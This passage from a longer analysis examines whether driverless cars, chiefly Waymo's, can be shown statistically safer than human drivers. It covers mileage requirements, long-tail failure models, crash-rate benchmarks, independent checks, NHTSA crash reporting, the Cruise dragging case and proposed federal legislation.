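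*Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock's study for the policy research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to US human drivers. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

The 275 million miles is a minimum, since by the same reasoning one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles and a second to about 578 million. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage needed to answer stricter questions.

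| What the cars must show, with 95 per cent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Their own rate to within 20 per cent, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 per cent below human drivers', with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

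"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety", and that no fleet could drive enough miles before release to prove its safety in terms of deaths. Fleets are now much larger. Waymo's driverless total must have passed 275 million miles in early July 2026. At its recent pace, the fleet would take about ten months to drive the 161 million miles needed to show a 20 per cent improvement in injuries, so statistical tests on injuries are now practical. Showing the same improvement in deaths would still take about 55 years at that pace, or 11 years if the fleet drove five times as much.

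Kalra and Paddock treated the fatality rate for human drivers as fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. Their benchmark also covered every kind of road and vehicle in the US, including motorcycles, while robotaxis drive mostly in cities.

### When the software changes

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the same system drove all the miles. If a fleet adding 50 million miles a quarter received new software every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles. If no one died in those miles, they would show only that the version's death rate was below about 18 per 100 million miles, which is about 16 times the human rate.

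Miles driven on older software still provide some evidence about the current release, because most of the software and its training data usually carry over, but counting them all as current overstates that evidence. Miles driven before August 2025, for example, could not have revealed the school-bus fault that Waymo introduced in that month's release.

Bayesian statistics offers a compromise. It starts with a prior, which is a range of plausible rates based on earlier evidence, and updates it with new data. One approach gives old miles a weight *w* between 0 and 1. With no deaths on either version, the bound becomes about

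3 / (*w* × old miles + new miles)

With 250 million old miles and 17 million new ones, weighting the old miles at 0.3 gives an upper bound of 3.3 deaths per 100 million miles, and counting them fully gives 1.1.

The choice of *w* is a judgement about how similar the versions are, and a company has an interest in choosing a high value. Simulation can help check it. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) proposed estimating how often a measure such as time to collision falls below a danger threshold in ordinary traffic. Testing both versions this way would reveal some regressions, but only in situations that the simulated traffic contains. Bayesian methods can recover part of the value of old miles, but they can't provide evidence about a failure that no test or drive has covered.

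### How many types are there?

In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, gave an example of a much heavier tail. He imagined two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles and then complete a billion miles of testing. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles, so testers see every kind about ten times and can fix them all. The second car faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, so testers see only 1 per cent of them. Fixing those reduces the rate to one surprise per 1.01 million miles.

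The basic model gives the same answers. In Koopman's worse case, finding and fixing failures works as intended but achieves almost nothing. But he assumed these numbers for the sake of argument and did not measure any fleet. On one slide, he put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution".

The recalls give some reason to doubt the extreme version. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed around freeway construction zones, floods and school buses within months, so at least some serious failures are common enough to find. But recalls naturally concern failures that repeat, and a fleet could have a few of these as well as thousands of one-off failures. Its failure rate would then fall quickly and level off.

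Koopman wrote in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations would help with edge cases. In *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (2026), he called it impracticable to solve them all and recommended human remote assistance for the rest. As an example of how this can go wrong, he gave the remote assistant's mistake about the Austin school bus in January 2026. He argued in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that companies need to take the effectiveness of remote assistance more seriously.

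### Why one sighting may not be enough

Even a failure that developers have recorded can be hard to train away. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) attribute this to how networks learn. Training repeatedly estimates which small change to the network's weights would improve its average performance. If only a fraction of the examples carry information about safety, the rest add noise to that estimate without improving it.

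Liu and Feng prove that if a fraction ρ of the examples is informative, training on all of them makes the variance of the estimate at least 1/ρ times as large as training on only the informative ones. If one example in a million is informative, a developer training on everything needs at least a million times as much data for an equally precise estimate. They recommend training on the rare events alone, including near misses that the car handled well, because the network has to learn what works as well as what fails. Feng later applied this idea in work on simulated adversaries, which kept only the dangerous moments for training.

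Liu and Feng assume in their proof that ordinary and informative examples produce equally large adjustments on average. This is plausible early in training, when the weights are nearly random. Later, once the network has mastered ordinary driving, ordinary examples might produce only small adjustments, which would reduce the noise. They present no driving experiment that measures the effect, and they use California's disengagement rate only to illustrate how rare failures are.

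In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), who both work at Mobileye, argue that the noise could persist because ordinary driving often has several correct answers, such as changing lanes now or in five seconds, while each recording shows only one. Even a network that has learned the right mixture of answers therefore keeps receiving adjustments in random directions.

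In their model, a rare situation has probability *p*. Over *T* training steps its useful signal grows in proportion to *pT*, while noise from common situations grows in proportion to √(*T*/*d*), where *d* is the number of dimensions in the input. The signal stands out only when

*T* is at least about 1 / (*dp*²)

A situation ten times as rare therefore needs 100 times as much training. Merely seeing it once takes only ten times as many miles.

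They then assume that the *i*-th most common situation occurs in proportion to *i*^(−β), a Zipf distribution. Under this assumption, error falls in proportion to *T*^(−(β−1)/2β). With β = 2, halving the error takes 16 times as much data. With β = 1.25, it takes about 1,000 times as much. If developers instead found and fixed each type of failure the first time it appeared, as in the basic model, halving the error with β = 1.25 would take 32 times as much driving. Deliberately finding failures and training on them would therefore greatly reduce the data needed, though reducing errors in the tail would still take a lot of driving.

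The mathematics applies to a small network with one hidden layer. In the training data, 90 per cent of the examples are of one common type, whose correct label is decided by a coin toss. With β = 1.25, the model matches the slow improvement that researchers have measured in language models, but Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua report no measurement of β for driving. Their estimate that a hundredfold cut in error could require 10²⁰ times as much data also relies on a trend from language models rather than driving data.

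Ordinary training minimises average error, so a very rare failure, such as not seeing a fallen motorcyclist in the road, has almost no effect on it. *Driving The Long Tail* (2026) proposes instead minimising the error on the worst scenario, averaged over many variations of that scenario so that one mislabelled image doesn't dominate. Mobileye's Meteor tool is meant to carry this out.

This works best if the tail is made up of failure classes that people can name. Mobileye's Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua claim that the tail is "enumerable" with the right tools, while Koopman thinks solving every edge case is infeasible. Mobileye's definition of a reproducible error favors its claim, because an error counts as reproducible if the software agent can name the scenario. Failures that the agent can't describe would then look like unrepeatable bad luck. Mobileye has not published a count of the remaining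 failure classes.

### The same work for each nine

Karpathy, who left Tesla in 2022, described progress as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. A demonstration that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine, and one that works 99 per cent of the time has two. Each further nine, he said, takes the same amount of work. He estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there, and recalled a Waymo demonstration drive around 2014 that was already perfect.

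Karpathy's rule can be consistent with the long-tail fleet, where each tenfold cut in failures takes ten times as many miles, because engineering work also depends on the number of repairs. Each tenfold step in rarity contains about 23 types of failure, so each further nine takes about 23 more repairs. The fixing work per nine stays constant while the driving needed to find the failures grows tenfold. The rule would then hold as long as a growing fleet, or better software for searching its recordings, supplied the rarer cases fast enough.

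If failures came from a short list, each further nine of reliability would take fewer repairs than the last. Karpathy's experience fits a long tail better, though the evidence is his recollection. He was unsure whether it had been two nines or three, and he did not define success in a way that would let anyone check the figure.

### Waymo's scaling study

The most extensive measurements come from *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). The Waymo researchers trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million adjustable weights, on 447,000 hours (about 5.6 million miles) of manual driving by Waymo's safety drivers. The models predicted how the car and the road users around it would move over the next 11 seconds.

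As the team increased the computing power used for training, along with the size of the models and the data, prediction error fell along a smooth curve:

error = *aC*^*b* + a constant

Here *C* is the computing power and *b* is negative. The researchers then gave the models a route to follow in closed-loop simulation, and the number of failed scenarios fell along a similar curve, also with a constant. For the same computing power, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed more data. The team suggests this may be because uncommon kinds of driving are hard to capture.

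If the constant is real, a model of this kind would keep failing some scenarios no matter how much computing power Waymo used. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect the constant comes mainly from the limited dataset, overlapping training examples and the simplified scene descriptions given to the models. They also caution that they tested too narrow a range of computing power to establish a law for driving failures.

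A failure in this study can be a collision or a car making much more or much less progress than the human driver did, so the curve mixes dangerous driving with differences in style. The dataset is also too small to reveal much about the far end of the tail, since a situation that arises once in 100 million miles would have only about a 5 per cent chance of appearing in the dataset's 5.6 million miles.

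## What the crash record shows about convergence

A failure in simulation matters because it might become a crash on the road. Every quarter Waymo compares its driverless cars' crashes with those of human drivers on a public web page, the Safety Impact hub. The data help show whether the cars are safer than human drivers and whether they are still improving. These are separate questions, because a company's cars could be much safer than human drivers for years without getting any better.

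By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. That is about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024. Crashes in which an airbag deployed were also 82 per cent rarer. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95 per cent rarer, with three where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, and injuries to anyone involved, including people outside its car.

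### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers start with state police crash records and state estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where its cars operate. They keep only passenger vehicles on surface streets and count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022. Over 3.2 trillion miles, that comes to 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The vehicle rate is the fair comparison because Waymo's own figure goes up whenever one of its cars is in a crash.

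They then make two large adjustments. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to police, so the researchers multiply the police figure by 1/0.68, or about 1.47. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage would be 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo concedes that the estimate is national and may not fit its cities. It makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so those benchmarks probably understate how often human drivers have such crashes.

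The second adjustment is for location. Suppose a city has a quiet half with 2 injury crashes per million miles and a busy half with 8. If people do three-quarters of their driving in the quiet half, the city's average is 3.5. A taxi fleet that splits its miles evenly between the two should be compared with 5. Waymo does this calculation with cells of about half a square mile. The change raised the injury benchmark from 2.97 to 3.84 when the company introduced it in October 2024, according to the hub's release notes (Waymo, 2025).

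| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

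The Bay Area accounts for 30 per cent of the miles but more than half of the crashes expected of human drivers, so the overall result depends heavily on the benchmark there. Leaving out the Bay Area lowers the reduction to about 73 per cent, which is still large.

The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into construction zones. It also does not test deaths separately, because Waymo has not driven enough miles. None of the cities it covers gets much snow.

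### Checks by outsiders

The most independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit research body. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) used crash reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and others had filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and cases in which the automation was not engaged, leaving 736 crashes. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. A deployed airbag was enough for a crash to count, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene was not.

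Only 159 crashes passed this test. Waymo's vehicles were involved in 89 of them, 64 in driverless operation. Over about 50 million driverless miles, those 64 crashes give a rate of roughly 1.3 per million miles, 68 per cent below the human rate. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, but the sample was small. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate was 81 per cent lower, almost the same as the company's own figure.

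The San Francisco results are puzzling because Waymo claims a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes there, while IIHS's figure is 35 per cent. The IIHS figure also covers crashes with only property damage, and California police records miss many of those, according to Waymo's release notes. Missing records would make human drivers look safer than they are. Streetsblog USA (2026) also suggested that inconsistent police reporting might explain the low figure. That is plausible, but Waymo's advantage in minor crashes may also be smaller in San Francisco than elsewhere.

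IIHS still depended on Waymo for the mileage, which the company publishes voluntarily, and for the descriptions of the crashes. Eric Teoh, who led the study, had earlier co-written guidelines for such comparisons with Waymo researchers. But the injury figures are probably sound, because a company that hid an injury crash from NHTSA would risk enforcement.

Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, worked with Waymo to study insurance claims instead of crash reports. According to Waymo's summary, its cars had 76 per cent fewer property-damage claims than human drivers over 3.8 million miles, and no bodily-injury claims. Over 25 million miles, they had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims. These reductions were larger than the reduction in injury crashes, probably because these claims are made mainly against the party held responsible, which leaves out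 many crashes that other drivers caused. Waymo employees co-wrote at least the first study, so it is only partly independent.

In *Do time of day and day of week matter* (2026), Waymo's Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues also tested whether the hours its cars drive distort the comparison with human drivers. They used Inrix traffic data to estimate human crash rates by hour, which peaked between midnight and 4 a.m. at two to six times the average, depending on the day and the type of crash. Waymo's cars drive more than people do at risky hours and in risky places, and human drivers with the same pattern would have 1.41 to 1.71 times the average crash rate. Against that benchmark, Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 77 to 88.

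### Objections to the comparison

Human driving is a low bar, as critics and a Streetsblog headline on the IIHS study have said, because the benchmark includes drunk, tired and speeding drivers. Matching by hour strengthens the objection, because some of the extra danger after midnight comes from drivers who have been drinking, and the adjustment credits Waymo with avoiding their crashes. Waymo reasonably replies that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody has mileage data for sober drivers alone. In Waymo's Chandler simulations, its software prevented only two more collisions than the model of an attentive human did, a far smaller gap than the one on the hub.

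Newer cars would make a harder benchmark because, as Waymo notes, they typically have better safety features. Swiss Re's larger study partly addresses this by comparing Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 86 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims.

Waymo's cars also drive some of their miles with nobody inside to hurt, which probably accounts for a little of the reduction in injuries. It can't account for most of it, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which airbags deployed fell by the same percentage.

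Quartz (2026) reported analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The benchmark comes from the same areas, so the comparison is fair there, but it doesn't predict how well the cars would drive in snowy towns or on rural roads.

These objections reduce Waymo's advantage but don't come close to removing it. On the surface streets where they operate, Waymo's cars injure people much less often than the average human driver does.

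### Whether the rate is still falling

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published their first comparison in 2024, covering 7.14 million miles to October 2023. They reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against a benchmark of 2.80. The latest rate is 0.67, which suggests that the cars got worse as the fleet grew.

The early crash rate is too uncertain to support that conclusion. It rests on about three crashes, which are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.09 to 1.2, and one more crash would have raised it to 0.56. Waymo has also changed its definitions. Until October 2024 it excluded crashes whose reports listed injury severity as unknown, and it then reclassified four older crashes. Waymo credits two outsiders, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, with prompting some of that month's changes. The benchmark of 2.80 predates the location weighting, which explains most of the benchmark's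 later rise.

Later editions have more data, but each averages over every mile since the start, so a recent change barely shows. Subtracting one edition's totals from the next gives the rate for the miles in between. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers the period to January 2025. The next three rows use the hub's editions for September 2025, December 2025 and March 2026. The crash counts for all rows except January 2025 are calculated from the published rates.

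| Data to | Total miles | Total injury crashes | Rate over all miles | Human benchmark | Rate since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 7.1 million | 3 | 0.41 | 2.80 | – |
| January 2025 | 56.7 million | 48 | 0.85 | – | 0.91 |
| September 2025 | 127.2 million | 94 | 0.74 | 3.97 | 0.65 |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 122 | 0.71 | 3.90 | 0.64 |
| March 2026 | 220.6 million | 156 | 0.71 | 3.91 | 0.68 |
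| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 183 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.53 |

The last column suggests that the rate fell during 2025 and perhaps again in the spring of 2026, but the evidence is not strong. The latest figure is based on only 27 crashes, so the true rate for that quarter could be anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.78. The March figure also includes all of Atlanta's earlier miles, because Waymo added the city in that edition. Even if the rate had never changed, a difference this large between the first 56.7 million miles and the rest would occur by chance roughly one time in ten.

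Changes in where the cars drive explain part of the fall. Most of the fall since September 2025 came from the Bay Area, where the rate dropped from 0.88 to about 0.48 on the newer miles. In Los Angeles, the rate fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. The Bay Area's human benchmark also fell, from 7.91 to roughly 5.6 on the newer miles, which suggests that Waymo had expanded onto easier streets. Waymo may also have revised its human data between editions.

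The percentage reduction partly corrects for this, because the human benchmark accounts for the streets where the cars drive. The reduction was 81.4 per cent for miles driven through September 2025 and 82.1 per cent through June 2026, which works out at about 83 per cent for the miles in between. Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers in the same places has therefore barely changed.

Waymo defends pooling crash data from all its software versions by arguing that smaller samples would have less statistical power and that studies of automatic braking also pool data from several manufacturers. This argument holds for comparing the cars with human drivers, but the pooled rate is little help in judging whether the latest release is safe. If a faulty release doubled the injury crash rate for a month, or about 17 million miles, the cars would have about 23 injury crashes instead of 11, and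 the published rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.71 per million miles.

Many failures never enter the crash data because they don't cause a crash. The software release that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses was in wide use from mid-September to mid-November 2025, yet the published injury rate fell between the September and December editions.

### What remains, and who hit whom

| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
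|---|---|---|---|
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| At a junction, between vehicles | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| All other types | about 55 | about 19 | about −65% |

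Almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear. The hub doesn't publish who was at fault, but IIHS looked at who struck whom. It found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and that other drivers ran into Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

This gives a rough breakdown of the 88 crashes. Front-to-rear crashes usually involve one striking and one struck vehicle, so human drivers would have hit the vehicle in front in about 85 of the 169. A 91 per cent reduction leaves about eight for Waymo. In the other 80, someone else hit the Waymo car, nearly as often as human drivers are hit from behind. IIHS's 40 per cent is more favourable, perhaps because IIHS left out complaints of pain that nobody would have reported to the police.

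The newsletter Understanding AI read the reports of all 45 Waymo crashes between mid-February and mid-August 2025 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 24 of them another vehicle hit a stationary Waymo car, and in seven another vehicle ran into the back of a moving one. Other road users were mostly or completely to blame for 37 of the 45. In one crash, a pickup truck came loose from the vehicle towing it and rolled backwards into a Waymo car at a traffic light.

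Four of the other eight had nothing to do with the driving software. A wheel fell off one car, and passengers in three others opened a door into a passing bicycle or scooter. Better software might have helped in the remaining four. Three were sideswipes, two of them by lorries on narrow streets. In the fourth, a Waymo car braked hard for a cat in Phoenix, and several cars behind ran into it and each other.

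If other people are mainly responsible for 37 in 45 crashes, then even software that never made a mistake would leave the crash rate at around 0.55 per million miles, not far below today's 0.67. Better driving could lower this rough floor a little, since a car that brakes earlier and more gently gives the driver behind more time, and one that waits in a better place may avoid a sideswipe. But Waymo's software can't stop other drivers from looking at their phones as they approach a red light.

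The crash rate therefore can't fall towards zero as developers fix failures, and a flat crash rate doesn't mean that the fixes have stopped working. Convergence concerns the crashes that the software causes. In the newsletter's sample, the software caused four crashes in roughly 50 million miles, or 0.08 per million. To show with any confidence that this rate had halved, Waymo would need about 300 million miles before the change and another 300 million after it.

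A cruder test, possible now, is to count only the types of crash in which a car's own driving probably matters most, leaving out front-to-rear crashes and those that follow an earlier collision. Waymo's cars had 42 of these in the 127 million miles to September 2025 and 30 in the 144 million miles after that, a fall from 0.33 to 0.21 per million miles. The human benchmark for the same types fell by about 14 per cent, so easier streets explain some of the drop. The rest could still be luck, with a probability of around one in five.

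Two smaller counts fit the same pattern. Since September 2025, the total number of single-vehicle injury crashes has stayed at two, and the total number of serious crashes has stayed at three. If the rate of serious crashes had been constant, there would be about a one-in-ten chance that all three fell in the earlier miles. Recent cases could still be added to the serious total, because Waymo classifies serious injuries from police reports and marks a case as unknown until it obtains one.

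Together, these figures make it more likely than not that the crashes Waymo can influence are becoming rarer. The improvement looks modest, far smaller than the fivefold drop the simple long-tail model would predict between 57 million and 271 million miles, though that model leaves out other drivers.

### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

No other company's record supports even this much analysis. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes by Cruise and 10 by Zoox from 2021 to 2024, but neither company published its driverless mileage, so outsiders could not calculate crash rates. Zoox reported its test mileage to California, but that total covers one state and mostly cars with safety drivers, so dividing the ten crashes by it would give a meaningless figure.

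Tesla's driverless taxis had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September 2026. Over that distance, human drivers in Austin, where some of these taxis run, would have had about six or seven injury crashes, and Waymo's cars about one. If Tesla's taxis had none, that would be fair evidence that they are safer than the average driver, but little evidence that they are as safe as Waymo's. A fleet with three times Waymo's injury crash rate would still have none about one time in 20, and would often have only one or two.

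Tesla's supervised software has driven more than 10 billion miles, but any crash rate for those miles measures the software and the owner together. If owners catch 99 of every 100 dangerous mistakes, the crash rate is a hundredth of the software's rate of dangerous mistakes. A low crash rate could therefore come from good software or from alert owners. IIHS also points out that supervised systems add risks, because monotony wears down a driver's attention and many people trust the software too much.

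Owners also choose when to switch the software on. They may use it mainly on motorways, where people crash less per mile than on the city streets in Waymo's data. A fair comparison would need Tesla's miles by road type and location, a definition of a crash that matches the one used in the human data, and a rule for crashes that happen just after the owner takes over, since the software may have caused them.

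Baidu and other companies run robotaxis in Chinese cities, but NHTSA's reporting order covers only US crashes, so its data don't include crashes in China. Even with full Chinese data, researchers would need a new benchmark based on Chinese streets and police records, with a different correction for underreporting.

### What the learning loop cannot take all the credit for

Waymo's largest advantages over human drivers are in crashes at junctions and crashes involving no other vehicle. Its software can't be impaired by alcohol or distracted by a phone, and the company designed it to keep to the speed limit. A driverless car with those properties would avoid many of the crashes that human drivers have, even if its developer had never learned from a failure on the road. In the Chandler simulations, ordinary careful driving was also enough to avoid the crash when the software replaced the driver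 who had started it.

Waymo's injury rate was already 85 per cent below the human benchmark over its first 7 million driverless miles, though that figure is uncertain because it is based on only three crashes. Most of what made the cars much safer than people was therefore in place before the driverless fleet had many failures to learn from. Some of it must have come from testing with safety drivers and retraining the software, which Waymo had been doing for more than a decade.

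The hardware contributes too. Lidar measures the distance to a pedestrian in the dark, and sensors around the car cover every direction at once. Maps show where to expect a stop line before the sensors can detect it. Retraining doesn't improve any of this, although it helps the software use it.

People also help the cars avoid crashes. Waymo calls its remote assistants part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. Its managers restrict service when they expect floods, and they took the cars off freeways after the construction-zone incidents. These decisions lower the crash rate without training the driving network.

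Separating these effects would require a controlled comparison, with old and new software driving the same streets in the same weeks. Waymo's gradual releases already come close to this. Injury crashes are too rare to reveal a difference between two versions in a few weeks, but hard braking, near misses and traffic violations happen often enough. Waymo does not publish version comparisons based on these events.

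## Company data and shared data on failures

Comparisons between software versions are only a small part of what driverless-car companies know and outsiders don't. The companies also have recordings of crashes and near misses, and tests built from past failures. Other developers see very little of this, so if one company's cars misread a police officer's hand signals, its rivals may not learn of the problem until their own cars make the same mistake.

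| Material | What the company keeps | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | Sensor logs from all or part of the fleet | Small research datasets and, from Waymo, driverless mileage |
| Takeovers and near misses | Clips, labels and simulations of what would have happened next | In California, monthly reports on some takeovers and on hard braking |
| Crashes | The full recording and the company's own analysis | A form filed with NHTSA, sometimes with parts blacked out |
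| Safety defects | The faulty software, the fix and the test results | A recall notice with a short chronology |
| Test suites | Thousands of scenes and the standard for passing each one | General descriptions of the method |

### What companies must report to NHTSA

NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in June 2021, requires more than a hundred manufacturers, suppliers and operators to report certain crashes. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025.

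A crash counts for reporting if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if the software handed control back just before the impact. A car can also be involved in a crash without touching anything, for example if it brakes for a cat and the cars behind it hit each other.

| Outcome of the crash | Level 3 to 5 system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, a deployed airbag, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
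| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | Report within five days | No report |
| Only damage, probably over $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |

If a Tesla on Full Self-Driving (Supervised) hits a parked lorry and needs towing, but nobody is hurt and no airbag deploys, Tesla doesn't have to report the crash under this order. Waymo would have to report the same crash within five days. Neither company has to report failures that don't involve a crash, so the order did not cover Waymo's school-bus violations or its stoppages in the San Francisco power cut.

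The deadline for reporting a crash to NHTSA starts when the company has "notice" of it, which can come from a news report, a lawsuit or the car itself, even if nobody has verified the information. A company whose cars automatically send it crash data will learn of far more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026) asked NHTSA to close this gap, so that no serious incident goes unreported "simply because of how a manufacturer chooses to access its vehicle data."

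Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of the form confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. These are the parts another developer would most want. NHTSA can refuse the request, and it treats everything else on the form as public. Tesla has had its written accounts withheld. Waymo's are public, so the newsletter Understanding AI could work out who was to blame in 45 Waymo crashes.

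The 2025 amendment gave companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes, and stopped requiring reports of level 2 crashes whose only serious result was a tow. *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, judged that the amendment significantly eased some duties but kept the order's basic structure. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* complained that the amendment did little about underreporting. The new form left out the crash's zip code, which NHTSA later restored. Researchers need the location to compare a crash rate with that of human drivers on the same streets.

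NHTSA's crash-reporting order doesn't require companies to report how many miles their vehicles drive, so the agency's data show the number of crashes but not the crash rate. A company that reports late or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, but its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car began to pull out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

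Cruise staff met officials from NHTSA, the California DMV and the city the next day. Senior people at the company already knew about the dragging by then. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise later hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had planned to play the full video without explaining it. Internet problems interrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody described the dragging aloud. The DMV said it had seen only the first part and had heard about the rest from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. Journalists saw footage that ended when the car first stopped.

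Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not establish that anyone had set out to deceive them. Cruise paid for the investigation, so that finding deserves some caution.

On 24 October the DMV took away Cruise's permission to run cars without drivers, and the company halted driverless operations across the US within days. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a crash, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. In December it cut about a quarter of its staff.

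Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA had also left out the dragging. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million in September 2024. That November, Cruise admitted to the US Justice Department that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay $500,000. The California Public Utilities Commission had already settled with Cruise for $112,500.

These penalties come to about $2.1 million, while General Motors had put more than $10 billion into Cruise. Losing its permits and the trust of regulators did Cruise far more damage than the penalties did, and it never restarted its driverless service. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. It cited the time and money the business would need and growing competition, so the crash was probably not the only reason.

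Cruise's first reports left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, which mattered to other developers too. Any driverless car that hits a person has to work out where that person is before it moves again, whatever sensors it uses. A company that read only those reports would not have known to test for this.

### Proposals in Congress and changes in 2026

The current order runs for three years from April 2025. NHTSA also needs clearance from the White House budget office to collect the information, and in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) it asked the office to reinstate the collection "with modifications".

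The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) is a bill that would replace the order for driverless cars and create a National Automated Vehicle Safety Data Repository, a federal store of crash reports that state agencies could also use. Companies would have to report their driverless mileage every quarter, which would let outsiders calculate crash rates for every fleet. This reporting requirement would end after five years.

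In other ways the bill requires less than the order. It covers only crashes that involve a death, a hospital trip, an airbag deployment, a towed vehicle or a vulnerable road user, so the monthly reports on minor crashes would stop. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety judged most of the reported crashes it studied too minor for a police report, which suggests that most current reports would no longer be filed. Companies would have to report within 30 days of the crash or 10 days of learning about it, whichever is later. An earlier draft gave them 20 days or 7, according to FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs*. The bill also omits the order's rule limiting confidentiality claims to three parts of the form.

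The bill would stop states from requiring their own reports on the crashes it covers, unless their rules were identical to the federal ones. Read literally, it would not affect California's reports on takeovers, hard braking and immobilised cars, since most of these events are not crashes.

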